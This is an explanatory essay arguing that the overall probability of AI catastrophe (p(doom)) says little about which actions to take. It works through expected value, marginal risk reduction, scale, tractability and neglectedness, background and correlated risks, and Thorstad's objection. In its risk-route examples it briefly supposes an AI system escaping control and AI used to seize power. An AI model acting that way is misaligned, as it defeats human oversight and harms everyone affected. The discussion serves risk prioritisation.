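# Why the overall probability of AI catastrophe says little about which actions to take

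## What is an overall probability of AI catastrophe, and when would it matter to a choice?

People who debate the dangers of AI often sum up their position with an overall probability of catastrophe, nicknamed p(doom). This is a person's single estimate of how likely AI is to lead to catastrophe, averaged over everything people might do about it. Catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, as in a world where people survive but never regain any control over their future.

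An overall probability of AI catastrophe expresses a person's degree of confidence that one will happen. It can't be measured as a frequency, because we can't repeat the century many times and count the catastrophes. Someone who says 20% thinks catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of five, and another person with the same evidence may give a much higher or lower figure.

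For years, the question was discussed mainly by a fairly small circle of researchers and bloggers. It reached the general news in September 2026, when a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned with a warning that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, puts lives at risk. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, then put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Scribner (2026) wrote in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that questions about p(doom) were rising.

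### How far apart the answers are

The broadest evidence is a series of surveys of people who publish at the leading AI venues, which the research project AI Impacts began in 2016. The newest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, ran in December 2024 and came out in 2026. Its median answer was 10%, according to Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a web page that collects such estimates. That is double the 5% of the 2023 survey, but some of the increase may be due to wording. The 2023 survey asked the question in four ways, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* shows that one of them already produced a median of 10%.

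People who work on the problem professionally tend to give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and the wider study of existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with nine people answering 70% or more. The question did not mention AI, so these estimates also include risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. The respondents were also attending a meeting about existential risk, and people who think the risk is negligible don't usually attend such meetings.

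Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, give much lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament, they put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the AI experts who took part put it at 3%. Serious estimates therefore range from below half a percent to near certainty.

The estimates vary partly because people disagree about the future and partly because they are answering different questions. Globaia sorts individual estimates into at least four questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will simply go very badly. Some of the 59 leaders drew the same distinctions, and one put extinction below 10% while seeing a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024)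 found that between 38% and 51% of researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The estimates also cover different periods. Hubinger's covers ten years, the leaders' runs to 2100, and the newest AI Impacts figure has no end date. If the danger is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is more pressing than a 25% chance by 2100, because it works out at about 1% a year rather than about 0.4%.

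### A forecast, averaged over what people do

Even with the event and the dates pinned down, an overall probability has a guess about human behavior built into it. To arrive at one, a person has to consider what companies and governments might do, how likely each course is, and how likely catastrophe is under each. The total is the weighted average, which most people take by feel. In symbols, with a₁, a₂ and so on for the possible courses:

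P(catastrophe) = P(a₁) × P(catastrophe given a₁) + P(a₂) × P(catastrophe given a₂) + …

Suppose a forecaster thinks governments have a one in five chance of agreeing on strict limits to AI development. The forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% with the limits and 30% without them, so the overall probability is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%. A second forecaster also gives the limits a one in five chance but thinks they would have no effect, and puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% either way. The two forecasters have the same overall probability, but only the first has a strong reason to campaign for the limits, because only the first thinks they would reduce the risk, in this case by 25 percentage points.

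The overall probability is therefore a spectator's forecast, not a comparison of options. Someone choosing between courses of action needs the separate terms, which nobody can recover from the sum. Even a low total can reflect alarm, since some people give a low number because they think racing ahead would be so obviously dangerous that humanity is bound to slow down first.

Published figures often don't make clear whether they are averages over all futures or estimates under one condition. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports Hubinger's 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards", which leaves out the futures where the safeguards exist. At a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a question from the 2023 researcher survey with the word "unimpeded" added in parentheses. Before the event, the median answer fell in the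 40–60% band, against 5% among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists several likely causes of the gap, including the self-selected audience and the added word. It is hard to tell how much the word affected the answers, but anyone who took it literally left out the futures in which somebody impedes AI.

Nearly everybody's choices hardly change the total risk, but the averaging still hides the difference they need to compare their options. Suppose the risk differs by a hundredth of a percentage point between someone's best and worst conduct. Their overall probability rounds to 25% under every option, so they can't use it to rank those options. They would need the hundredth of a point that the rounding removed.

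### Expected value, and two ways to measure a cut in risk

The standard way to compare options with uncertain results is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a shopkeeper has $1,000 of stock and a 10% chance of losing it all to thieves this year, the expected loss is $100. A new lock that cut the chance to 4% would cut the expected loss to $40. The lock is therefore worth $60 to the shopkeeper, who should buy it only if it costs less than that.

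The same arithmetic applies to catastrophe, with much larger and vaguer stakes. Let V stand for the difference in value between a future that escapes catastrophe and one that does not. An action that lowers the probability of catastrophe has an expected benefit of V multiplied by the size of the cut. Lowering the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.01 × V, and lowering it from 20% to 18% is worth twice that. (This treats V as fixed whatever the risk is, which is open to doubt, since a future full of other dangers may be worth less to save.)

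People can measure a reduction in risk in percentage points (an absolute reduction) or as a share of the existing risk (a relative reduction). Lowering the risk from 20% to 19% is an absolute reduction of one point and a relative reduction of one twentieth. Lowering it from 20% to 18% doubles these to two points and one tenth. If everyone starts from 20%, both measures rank actions in the same order, so it makes little difference which one people use.

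Cuts from 20% to 19% and from 2% to 1.9% both remove one twentieth of the risk, but the first is worth ten times as much because it removes a full percentage point rather than a tenth of one. A claim such as "this program would reduce the risk by 5%" can't be evaluated until the speaker says whether it means five percentage points or 5% of the existing risk. If an action removes a fixed number of points, its benefit doesn't depend on the level of risk, except that no action can remove more risk than there is. If it removes a fixed share, its benefit is proportional to the level of risk. Much of the dispute about p(doom) is over which description fits real actions better.

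### When a number matters to a choice

A number matters to a choice if learning its true value could change which option is best. The "true value" of a probability means something like the estimate a careful person would reach with much better evidence, not a hidden constant of nature.

A number can be important, alarming and worth arguing about and still fail this test. Suppose the lock from the earlier example is priced at $30 and lowers the chance of theft by six percentage points, whatever that chance is to begin with. If the shopkeeper learns that the chance is 50% and not 10%, the lock is still worth $60 and still a good buy. Learning that the lock lowers the chance by only two points would change the decision, because the lock would then be worth $20, which is less than its price.

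Now suppose the lock removes 60% of whatever risk there is. If the chance of theft is 50%, the lock lowers it by 30 percentage points and is worth $300. If the chance is 2%, the lock lowers it by 1.2 points and is worth $12, so the shopkeeper shouldn't buy it. Whether to buy the lock therefore depends on the level of risk. But if the shopkeeper is choosing between that lock and another at the same price that removes only 40% of the risk, the first is better at any level of risk.

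Whether an overall probability passes the test therefore depends on who is choosing and what the options are. A donor who has already set money aside for AI safety and is choosing between two research groups is like the shopkeeper comparing locks, and the precise figure might not affect that choice. The figure could decide the matter for a government considering whether to spend any of its budget on AI, which is closer to the shopkeeper who may buy nothing.

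### Who has made the critique

Tim Tyler, a commenter on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, was using the term "p(DOOM)" by 2010, before the objections to it appeared. The term spread widely only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

That same year, the pseudonymous blogger harsimony made an early version of the critique in *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, arguing that once the risk is above 1%, refining the number changes few priorities. A commenter who works on prioritization replied that reliable values would be worth more than billions of dollars of risk reduction. Early in 2024, Isaac criticized the term, mainly for its vagueness, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. Isaac noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently used it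 for the chance that AI kills everyone at any point in the indefinite future. A reader of the post addressed choices more directly, objecting that the number isn't conditioned on anything people do about the risk.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of extinction from AI, made the same complaint in a thread on X, which *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reprinted on LessWrong in 2025. Yudkowsky's first objection was "you want action-conditional doom", and the second was that people with the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen. The person who reprinted the thread had assumed until then that Yudkowsky more or less invented the idea of p(doom). Another reader thought Yudkowsky had at least prompted it with a 2022 essay that described humanity's chances in log-odds, a scale on which each doubling or halving of the odds is a step of the same size.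 Yudkowsky replied that the essay was about fighting for changes in the log-odds and never tried to give an absolute number.

The argument resumed on LessWrong in 2026. Critics now added that a bare number sounds fatalistic, as if people could not affect the outcome. The host of a podcast that asks its guests the question defended it as a rough first way to sort opinions.

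## What makes one action against AI risk worth more than another?

The simplest case to work out is a one-off risk, a danger that humanity faces once and then has behind it. Call its probability p, and let V again stand for the value of escaping catastrophe. Counting from catastrophe as zero, the future has an expected value of (1 − p) × V before anybody acts. An action that lowers the risk by d percentage points raises this to (1 − p + d) × V. Subtract the old value from the new one and p drops out:

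value of the action = d × V − cost

The cost is whatever else the money or time could have achieved, measured in the same units as V. Two people who agree that a project would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point should agree on its benefit, 0.001 × V, even if one puts the overall probability at 15% and the other at 85%.

The quantity d is the action's marginal effect, which is the probability of catastrophe without the action minus the probability with it. It is negative if the action backfires. An overall probability is an average of these two probabilities, so it doesn't reveal the difference between them, as with the two forecasters who both arrived at 25%.

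### God's coin

People mix up p and d most easily when they argue about whether AI safety is a "Pascal's mugging". This is an offer of an enormous reward at a tiny probability, where multiplying the two makes a plainly bad deal look good. Some people dismiss AI safety work as a Pascal's mugging, and others reply that it can't be one because p(doom) is high. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, the philosopher Thornley (2026) argues that both groups are wrong, and uses a story to show what is wrong with the reply.

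Suppose that at the end of time, God will flip a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven (heads) or hell (tails). A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You put the chance that the stranger can do this at one in a "bajillion", and the stranger points out that the coin will settle the fate of ten bajillion people. You say this sounds like a Pascal's mugging. The stranger answers that it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50%.

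Nobody would hand over a wallet over that answer, because the chance of disaster is 50% if you walk away and almost exactly 50% if you pay.

Oddly, strict expected value still favors handing over the wallet. The stranger's help matters only if the coin would otherwise have landed tails, so d is half of one in a bajillion, and across ten bajillion people that comes to five people saved from hell in expectation. This is the puzzle of Pascal's mugging, and philosophers disagree about how to resolve it. But the puzzle comes from a huge V and a tiny d, and a high p doesn't solve it. If the coin decided the fate of only a million people, the offer's expected value would be close to zero, even though the chance of hell would still be 50%.

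One reader of Thornley's LessWrong post defended people who cite a high p(doom), saying that they are usually talking about what governments or society should do and assume that society could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley accepted this for governments, but said that for a single person the step from "the risk is high" to "you can avert it" is "way too doubtful to leave implicit". The same p can support government action and be nearly irrelevant to a student choosing a career, because the government's d may be millions of times larger.

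Another reader pointed out that tiny effects add up. If 10,000 people each lower the risk by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, together they lower it by a full point, which is too large to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging. This seems right, as long as the last people to join achieve about as much as the first. But each person's contribution is still worth only its own d × V.

Thornley does think an ordinary person's chance of making the difference is high enough to justify working on AI safety. Thornley's reasons are that the outcome is still unsettled and that almost everyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. This is at least an argument about d, but not a very strong one, since the same is true of a great many people and they can't all have much influence.

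### The three factors

Nobody can observe d, so people try to build it up from pieces that are easier to guess. The usual pieces are scale, tractability and neglectedness. They have a standard definition in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written by an organization that advises people on how to do good with their careers:

- scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
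- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness together cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Scale is how good it would be to solve the whole problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is how much of the problem would be solved by doubling the resources. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from each extra dollar. For a field that spends $100 million a year, an extra $1 million is a 1% increase. If doubling that field's budget would solve 5% of its problem, the extra million would solve roughly a hundredth of that, or 0.05%.

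In a talk, Cotton-Barratt (2016) wrote the same breakdown using calculus, defining neglectedness as one divided by the total work already going into the problem. Cotton-Barratt called the breakdown mathematically trivial because it only adds terms that cancel. It is still useful, because someone who has no idea what a dollar achieves may have some idea of each factor.

In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) arrived at nearly the same three factors by a less trivial route, without setting out to reproduce them. The starting point was a research problem that might be easy or might take a thousand times the work done so far. The benefit of an extra dollar came out as k × B ÷ z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is the money spent to date and k is a constant. B behaves like scale, 1 ÷ z like neglectedness and k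 like tractability.

One version of the formula applies to fields with many funders. Suppose nuclear fusion research gets $5 billion a year, success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. The return is (1,000 ÷ 5) × (0.5 ÷ 4.6), or about $22 for each dollar, where 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100. If the same chance of success took 10,000 times the spending, the logarithm would double, so the return would only halve, to about $11. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt thinks tractability usually matters less than the other two factors. The exceptions are problems that may have no solution, or that nobody could solve soon.

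### Where the overall probability goes

For AI risk, the problem is the risk itself, and its scale is the value of removing all of it, p × V. Someone who doubles their p(doom) therefore doubles their estimate of the scale, and might naturally conclude that any work on the problem is now worth twice as much.

Whether a higher probability of catastrophe, p, makes a project more valuable depends on tractability, which measures progress as a share of the problem. A project that lowers p by exactly one percentage point solves a tenth of the problem if p is 10%, but only a fiftieth if p is 50%. At 50%, the problem is five times larger and the share solved is five times smaller, so the project is worth 0.01V either way, where V is the value lost in a catastrophe. A project that removes a tenth of the risk at any p is worth more when p is higher, because it solves the same share of a larger problem.

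| What the action removes | Worth if p = 10% | Worth if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 0.01V | 0.01V |
| One tenth of the risk | 0.01V | 0.05V |

80,000 Hours' guide for general readers, *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, leans toward the second row. It treats the effect of an intervention as "often proportional to the size of that problem". In one of its examples, curing a disease that affects a million people does 100 times as much good as curing one that affects 10,000. This is right for a cure, since the same discovery helps every patient.

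Some work on AI might reduce risk by a fixed proportion. A test that caught one in ten dangerous systems before release would remove more risk if there were more dangerous systems. Other work closes off a single route to catastrophe, and the amount of risk it removes depends little on the other routes. Suppose preventing the theft of one company's most capable model lowers the total probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. If a forecaster then grows more worried about an unrelated route and raises the total from 10% to 50%, preventing the theft still removes about one point.

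We can often choose between two projects without knowing whether both remove a fraction of the risk or both remove a fixed number of percentage points. Suppose two research programs cost the same, and one removes a tenth of the risk while the other removes a twentieth. If p is the probability of catastrophe and V is the value of preventing it, the programs are worth 0.1 × p × V and 0.05 × p × V, so the first is the better buy at any p. Two programs that each remove a fixed number of points also keep their order. The level of risk can change how both programs compare with a malaria charity, whose benefits don't depend on p, without changing which of the two is the better buy.

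The overall probability of catastrophe, p, can change the ranking of actions in two situations. The first is when the projects are of different kinds. The table's two actions are worth the same at p = 10%, but the one-point cut is worth twice as much as the one-tenth cut at 5%, and a fifth as much at 50%. The second is when costs differ and the money could do good elsewhere. Suppose one program removes a tenth of the risk at a cost equivalent to 0.004V, and another removes a twentieth at a cost of 0.001V. At p = 10%, the larger program has the higher net value, 0.006V against 0.004V. At p = 4%, it only breaks even, while the smaller program still gains 0.001V. A funder who has already set a budget for AI can avoid this second problem by ranking projects by risk removed per dollar.

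### Anywhere from 1% to 99%

*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, an early critique by harsimony, argues that the exact probability matters little once it is above 1%. Harsimony put nuclear war, pandemics and everything else below a 1% chance of existential catastrophe this century, so AI takes priority over other dangers as soon as its risk passes 1%. As for choosing between AI projects, harsimony thought people should try as many approaches as they can, as fast as they can, whatever the level of risk, and challenged readers to name a project they would fund if the risk were 90–99% but exclude if it were 1–10%.

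The claim about projects is convincing for a donor with a fixed AI budget, if the available projects work in similar ways. It is less convincing for anyone considering a measure that requires a large sacrifice, such as a long delay before releasing a system. If projects remove a fixed share of the risk, the same project is worth 99 times as much at the top of harsimony's range as at the bottom.

Whether a factor of 99 is large depends on how well anyone can estimate the other factors. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two extra points mean ten times the impact, and is reasonably confident in a ranking only when scores differ by at least four points. Raising the estimated probability of catastrophe from 1% to 99% adds almost exactly four points. People argue fiercely over whether the probability is 10% or 50%, but that difference adds only about 1.4 points, well below the four-point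 threshold.

The claim about dangers has a bigger flaw, because it ranks them by size alone. A commenter objected that even if AI is the largest existential risk, a donation might do more good elsewhere: "You need to multiply by the amount of change you think you can have." harsimony agreed and didn't know of any work that tried to estimate how much different projects would reduce the risk.

While defending the post, harsimony also mistakenly claimed that lowering the risk from 10% to 1%, or from 99% to 90%, makes the future's expected value ten times larger in either case. Only the cut from 99% to 90% does that, because it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The cut from 10% to 1% reduces the risk tenfold, but it raises the chance of survival only from 90% to 99%, which multiplies the expected value by 1.1.

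Even so, harsimony is right that the starting point doesn't matter much for these two cuts. Each adds nine percentage points to the chance of survival, so each is worth 0.09V. Multiples are the wrong thing to compare. Someone who compared them would choose to raise humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 2%, which doubles it, over raising it from 90% to 99%, even though the second adds eight more percentage points.

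### Is it a good sign that few people work on a problem?

Neglectedness is the easiest of the three factors to measure, because anyone can count money and staff. It is also the most likely to persuade somebody that their own contribution would matter. The reasoning is that people take the best opportunities first. Cotton-Barratt compares this to a gold field where the first arrivals pick nuggets off the ground and later ones need heavy machinery. In AI safety, the first book on superintelligence mattered more than the 101st would.

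Cotton-Barratt has also argued that the expected benefits of research often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Each doubling of a field's funding then solves about the same share of the problem, whether it is from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. If two problems are equally large and equally tractable, but one gets a tenth as much money as the other, an extra dollar does about ten times as much good on the less funded problem.

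By that reasoning, the value of an extra dollar for AI safety may have fallen a long way in two years. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that created the first version of the three-factor framework, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. If the whole field grew at that pace and returns are logarithmic, a dollar in 2026 does about a sixth of what it did in 2024. A p(doom) that stayed at 20% throughout would not reflect this drop.

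The AI safety field is still small compared with the AI industry. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called investment in such roles a rounding error beside the money that goes into making AI more powerful. This gap may be a good reason for alarm, but the framework defines neglectedness differently, dividing by the resources that already go into safety. If AI companies doubled their spending on more powerful systems, safety would look twice as neglected in Olson's comparison, but its neglectedness in the framework wouldn't change.

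Cotton-Barratt distinguishes how much the world should spend on a problem in total from how much good the next dollar would do. A high probability of catastrophe, together with some reason to think the risk can be reduced, is a good argument for a large total. But the next dollar's value also depends on how much of that total others have already supplied.

A problem may also be neglected because it is too hard to solve. Hardly anyone is trying to build a perpetual motion machine, which would be very useful but is impossible. Research into the causes of ageing is a more realistic case. According to 80,000 Hours, ageing accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health, but only a tiny number of institutes work on preventing its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. 80,000 Hours therefore treats neglect as a good sign only when other people have bad reasons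 for not working on a problem.

AI risk is neglected partly for bad reasons. Most of the people who would benefit from a safe transition haven't been born, so they can't vote or pay for it, and 80,000 Hours thinks society badly undervalues their interests. That explains why too little work would be done even if the work were effective, but it doesn't show that the work is effective. Judging that requires looking at what an extra researcher would do.

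Returns can also increase before they start to diminish. 80,000 Hours says this may happen while fewer than 100 people work on an issue. When covid appeared, a second million dollars for vaccines would have achieved almost nothing without the billions needed to test, manufacture and deliver them.

Other problems pay off only when somebody finishes them, like a mathematical proof that is useless without its last step. Parts of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, may be like this. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* has a simple model of how much extra effort helps in such a case. Suppose nobody knows how much work a solution takes, and each doubling of effort within some range is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Then raising total effort from z₀ to z₁ increases the chance of success by

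log(z₁ ÷ z₀) ÷ log(y ÷ x)

where x and y are the lowest and highest amounts of work that might be enough.

Suppose a solution could take anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 years of researchers' time, and the world is on course to supply 5,000. Doubling that to 10,000 adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. If the range were only 1,000 to 100,000, the same doubling would add 15 points. Someone who treated a best guess of 8,000 as certain would conclude that the extra 5,000 was sure to turn failure into success. The post instead recommends a "moderate fatalism", which accepts that your work probably won't decide the outcome but holds that the small chance it will can still be worth the effort.

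*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* also shows that multiplying the average values of the factors can give the wrong answer. Imagine a sealed box that holds one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin flip. One pays $1,000 and is practically impossible, and the other pays $1 and is trivially easy. An attempt is worth less than $1, because the large prize comes only with the impossible puzzle. But multiplying the average prize of about $500 by the average chance of success, about a half, gives about $250.

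The same thing can happen with p(doom). Suppose a donor thinks AI is equally likely to be very hard or fairly easy to make safe. In the hard case, the risk is 90% and a certain project would remove a thousandth of it, or 0.09 percentage points. In the easy case, the risk is 10% and the project would remove a fifth of it, or two points. The project's expected effect is a little over one point. But the donor's overall probability is 50% and the average share removed is about a tenth, so multiplying the two gives about five points. Both averages are correct, but multiplying them overstates the project's effect almost fivefold.

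The factors also depend on where people draw a problem's borders. The LessWrong post *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, about back-of-the-envelope calculations with the three factors, explains that adding neighboring problems that almost nobody works on can raise a cause's score without turning up anything useful to do, because the cause gets larger while its total funding barely changes. "AI safety" is easy to stretch this way, since it can cover anything from software bugs to the balance of power between countries. The post suggests that it can help to skip the factors and estimate a promising project's cost-effectiveness directly. For a project against AI risk, that means estimating d and comparing it with the project's cost.

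## Do other dangers in the same period lower the value of reducing one risk?

Even if an AI project succeeds completely, a pandemic or a nuclear war can still ruin humanity's prospects in the same decades. How much this lowers the project's value depends on the background risk, meaning the risk from sources the project doesn't affect.

Suppose AI has a probability a of causing catastrophe this century, and everything else together has a probability b. Suppose also that the two are independent, so that learning whether one would happen tells you nothing about the other. Humanity survives, in the sense of avoiding catastrophe altogether, only if it escapes both:

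chance of survival = (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A project that lowers AI risk by c percentage points makes the first bracket larger by c. Its marginal effect on the total risk, d, is therefore

d = c × (1 − b)

If b is 10%, a one-point cut in AI risk adds 0.9 points to the chance of survival. It adds 0.5 points if b is 50%, and only 0.1 points if b is 90%. The rest is lost because another danger ruins some of the futures that the project saves from AI.

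The level of AI risk, a, doesn't appear in the formula for d. The factor (1 − b) is the same for every project that affects only AI risk, so it can't change which of those projects is best. It can change how they compare with work on the other dangers, because a one-point cut in b adds (1 − a) points to the chance of survival. If AI risk is 20% and background risk is 90%, cutting background risk by one point adds 0.8 points and cutting AI risk by one point adds 0.1, so at the same price, work on the background risk is the better choice.

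This result surprises people. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example in which humanity faces two catastrophes, with a 4% chance of surviving one and a 40% chance of surviving the other. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% instead of 3.2%.

With less extreme numbers, the effect is modest. In a forum discussion of the paper, Elga compared a danger that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with one that it has a 99% chance of surviving. The same small improvement does 10% more good when made to the more dangerous one. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the total existential risk this century at one in six. On that estimate, the risks other than AI total at most one in six, so a cut in AI risk keeps at least five sixths of its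 value. Someone who agrees with harsimony that all the other dangers are below 1% can ignore them in this calculation.

### Five routes to catastrophe

The discount can be much larger for people with a high p(doom), because AI itself may threaten humanity in several ways. Suppose there are five independent routes to an AI catastrophe, such as a stolen model or a system that escapes control, and each has a 20% chance. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.8^5, or about 32.8%, which makes the total risk about 67.2%.

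| Routes closed | Chance of survival | Points added by the latest closure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | – |
| 1 | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| 2 | 51.2% | 10.2 |
| 3 | 64.0% | 12.8 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 16.0 |
| 5 | 100% | 20.0 |

Closing one route raises the chance of survival by 8.2 percentage points, but would raise it by 20 if that route were the only danger. Closing all five raises it by 67.2 points, more than eight times as much as closing one. Each closure adds a quarter more than the one before it, because fewer dangers remain that could still cause a catastrophe.

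A forecaster who puts the whole 67.2% on a single route has the same p(doom) but should value the fixes very differently, because closing that route removes all the risk.

The same algebra applies to the example of preventing the theft of a company's most capable model. Suppose this would lower the total risk from 10% to 9%, and a forecaster then discovers an independent route to catastrophe that raises the total from 10% to 50%. Preventing the theft would now lower the total by only about 0.56 percentage points. It would still lower the total by a full point if the new route threatened only futures in which the theft did no harm.

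Increasing returns also make the value of a fix depend on what other people do. If five donors each consider closing one route and assume that the others will fail, each expects to add 8.2 points. If all five succeed, they add an average of 13.4 points each. A donor who is confident that the other four will succeed should expect to add 20. Spending on any one route may still have diminishing returns.

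A measure that acts on every route at once has the same advantage. Halving the risk on one route, from 20% to 10%, adds 4.1 points. Halving it on all five adds 26.3 points, more than five times as much. A high total from many routes is therefore a reason to look for broad measures, such as slowing a race that makes every route more likely, if they don't require giving up too much.

Elga and colleagues tested how well people handle such problems. They asked 783 people in the United States to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent disasters, aiming to avoid all three. The participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. In a second experiment, one group also saw how many times higher the chance of avoiding each disaster would be if the full budget were spent on it. That group's choices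 were no better, and 59% of its members failed a check question, compared with about a third in the other groups.

The participants were members of the public, and officials might do better. But the researchers suggest describing whole plans and labeling each with its effect on the total risk, which makes sense for anyone comparing AI projects. In the five-route example, "this closes a 20% route" sounds as if it cuts the total risk by 20 percentage points, but it cuts it by 8.2.

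### When the dangers are connected

Independence is a convenient assumption, and often a false one. Ord expects some positive correlation between most pairs of existential risks, meaning that they tend to occur in the same futures. He suggests starting with independence and then checking how the answer would change if the risks were correlated or anticorrelated. Here is that check for a 10% risk and a 20% risk:

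| How the two risks are related | Total risk | Points gained by removing the 10% risk | Points gained by removing the 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never occur in the same future | 30% | 10 | 20 |
| They are independent | 28% | 8 | 18 |
| The smaller occurs only where the larger does | 20% | 0 | 10 |

Ord measures the importance of an existential risk by how much it contributes to total risk. By that measure, a 20% risk is twice as important as a 10% risk only if the two can never both occur. If they are independent, the larger one is 2.25 times as important.

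War between great powers could create a positive correlation between other risks. Ord thinks such a war adds more than a percentage point to existential risk over the next century, according to the notes to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the war has a 25% chance of happening, and that an AI catastrophe and an engineered pandemic each have a 50% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each then has an overall probability of 20%, and the total risk is 33%. Removing all the AI risk raises the chance of survival by 13 percentage points, compared with 16 if the two dangers were independent, because AI catastrophes happen disproportionately in futures with a war, where a pandemic is also more likely. Preventing the war raises the chance of survival by 14 points, even though some risk from both AI and pandemics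 remains.

Some routes to an AI catastrophe are negatively correlated because they need opposite conditions. One company far ahead of its rivals might use AI to seize power permanently. In a close race, a company might release an unsafe system because it fears losing. If each route has a 20% chance and they never occur in the same future, the total is 40%, and preventing the seizure of power lowers the total by the full 20 points. But this assumes that the fix doesn't create the other danger, as breaking up the leading company might do by starting a race.

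Other dangers can also raise the value of reducing one risk. *Combination existential risks* (Brennan, 2019) considers cases where several events together cause an extinction that none would have caused alone, such as a nuclear war followed by a pandemic. Suppose humanity could survive either event but not both, and the two are independent, with probabilities a for the war and b for the pandemic. The risk of extinction is then a × b. Lowering a by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by b percentage points, so a more likely pandemic makes it more valuable to prevent the war. Preventing either event removes the whole risk, so preventing both adds nothing.

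*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticizes researchers for treating existential risks as nearly independent, citing Ord's *The Precipice* as an example. This is a fair complaint about lists that give each danger its own percentage, but Ord does discuss how the risks are connected. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four readers wrote for a contest to find flaws, calls his mathematics of combining risks very solid.

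Those readers were less satisfied with Ord's rule for dividing money. If all risks are equally tractable, or if nobody knows which is more tractable, Ord would divide resources among them in proportion to their contributions to the total risk. The readers traced this rule to an article by Cotton-Barratt that offers it as a conjecture. The rule does follow if the risks are small and each doubling of spending on a risk cuts it by the same fraction, whichever risk it is. If instead each dollar lowers any risk by the same number of percentage points, a small budget should all go to the largest risk.

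Adding risks into one total also assumes that the catastrophes are about equally bad. According to EA Forum's *Total existential risk*, Ord recognizes AI as an exception because it can increase the risk of catastrophe while also bringing humanity closer to its potential. Judging AI only by what it adds to the total leaves out that benefit.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that background risk can make work on existential risk far less valuable than its supporters think. Thorstad's main example is an influential 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagined a $250 billion program that would remove 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe. They assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years, which puts 10¹⁶ years of life at stake. Using three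 estimates of the biological risk, they found that the program would cost between about 12 cents and $1,600 per year of life saved.

These figures leave out every other way that humanity could end. They also treat the number of catastrophes and the length of the future as separate quantities, although a more dangerous future is likely to be shorter. Thorstad corrected this by assuming a fixed total risk r in every century, of which b is biological. Removing 1% of the biological risk then adds

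10¹² × 0.01b ÷ (r × (r − 0.01b))

years of life. If r is much larger than b, this is close to 10¹² × 0.01b ÷ r², so doubling the total risk makes the program about a quarter as valuable.

| Biological risk per century | Original cost per year of life | Cost if total risk is 1% per century | Cost if total risk is 20% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $0.25 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 |
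| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $30 to $1,500 | $12,500 to $625,000 |

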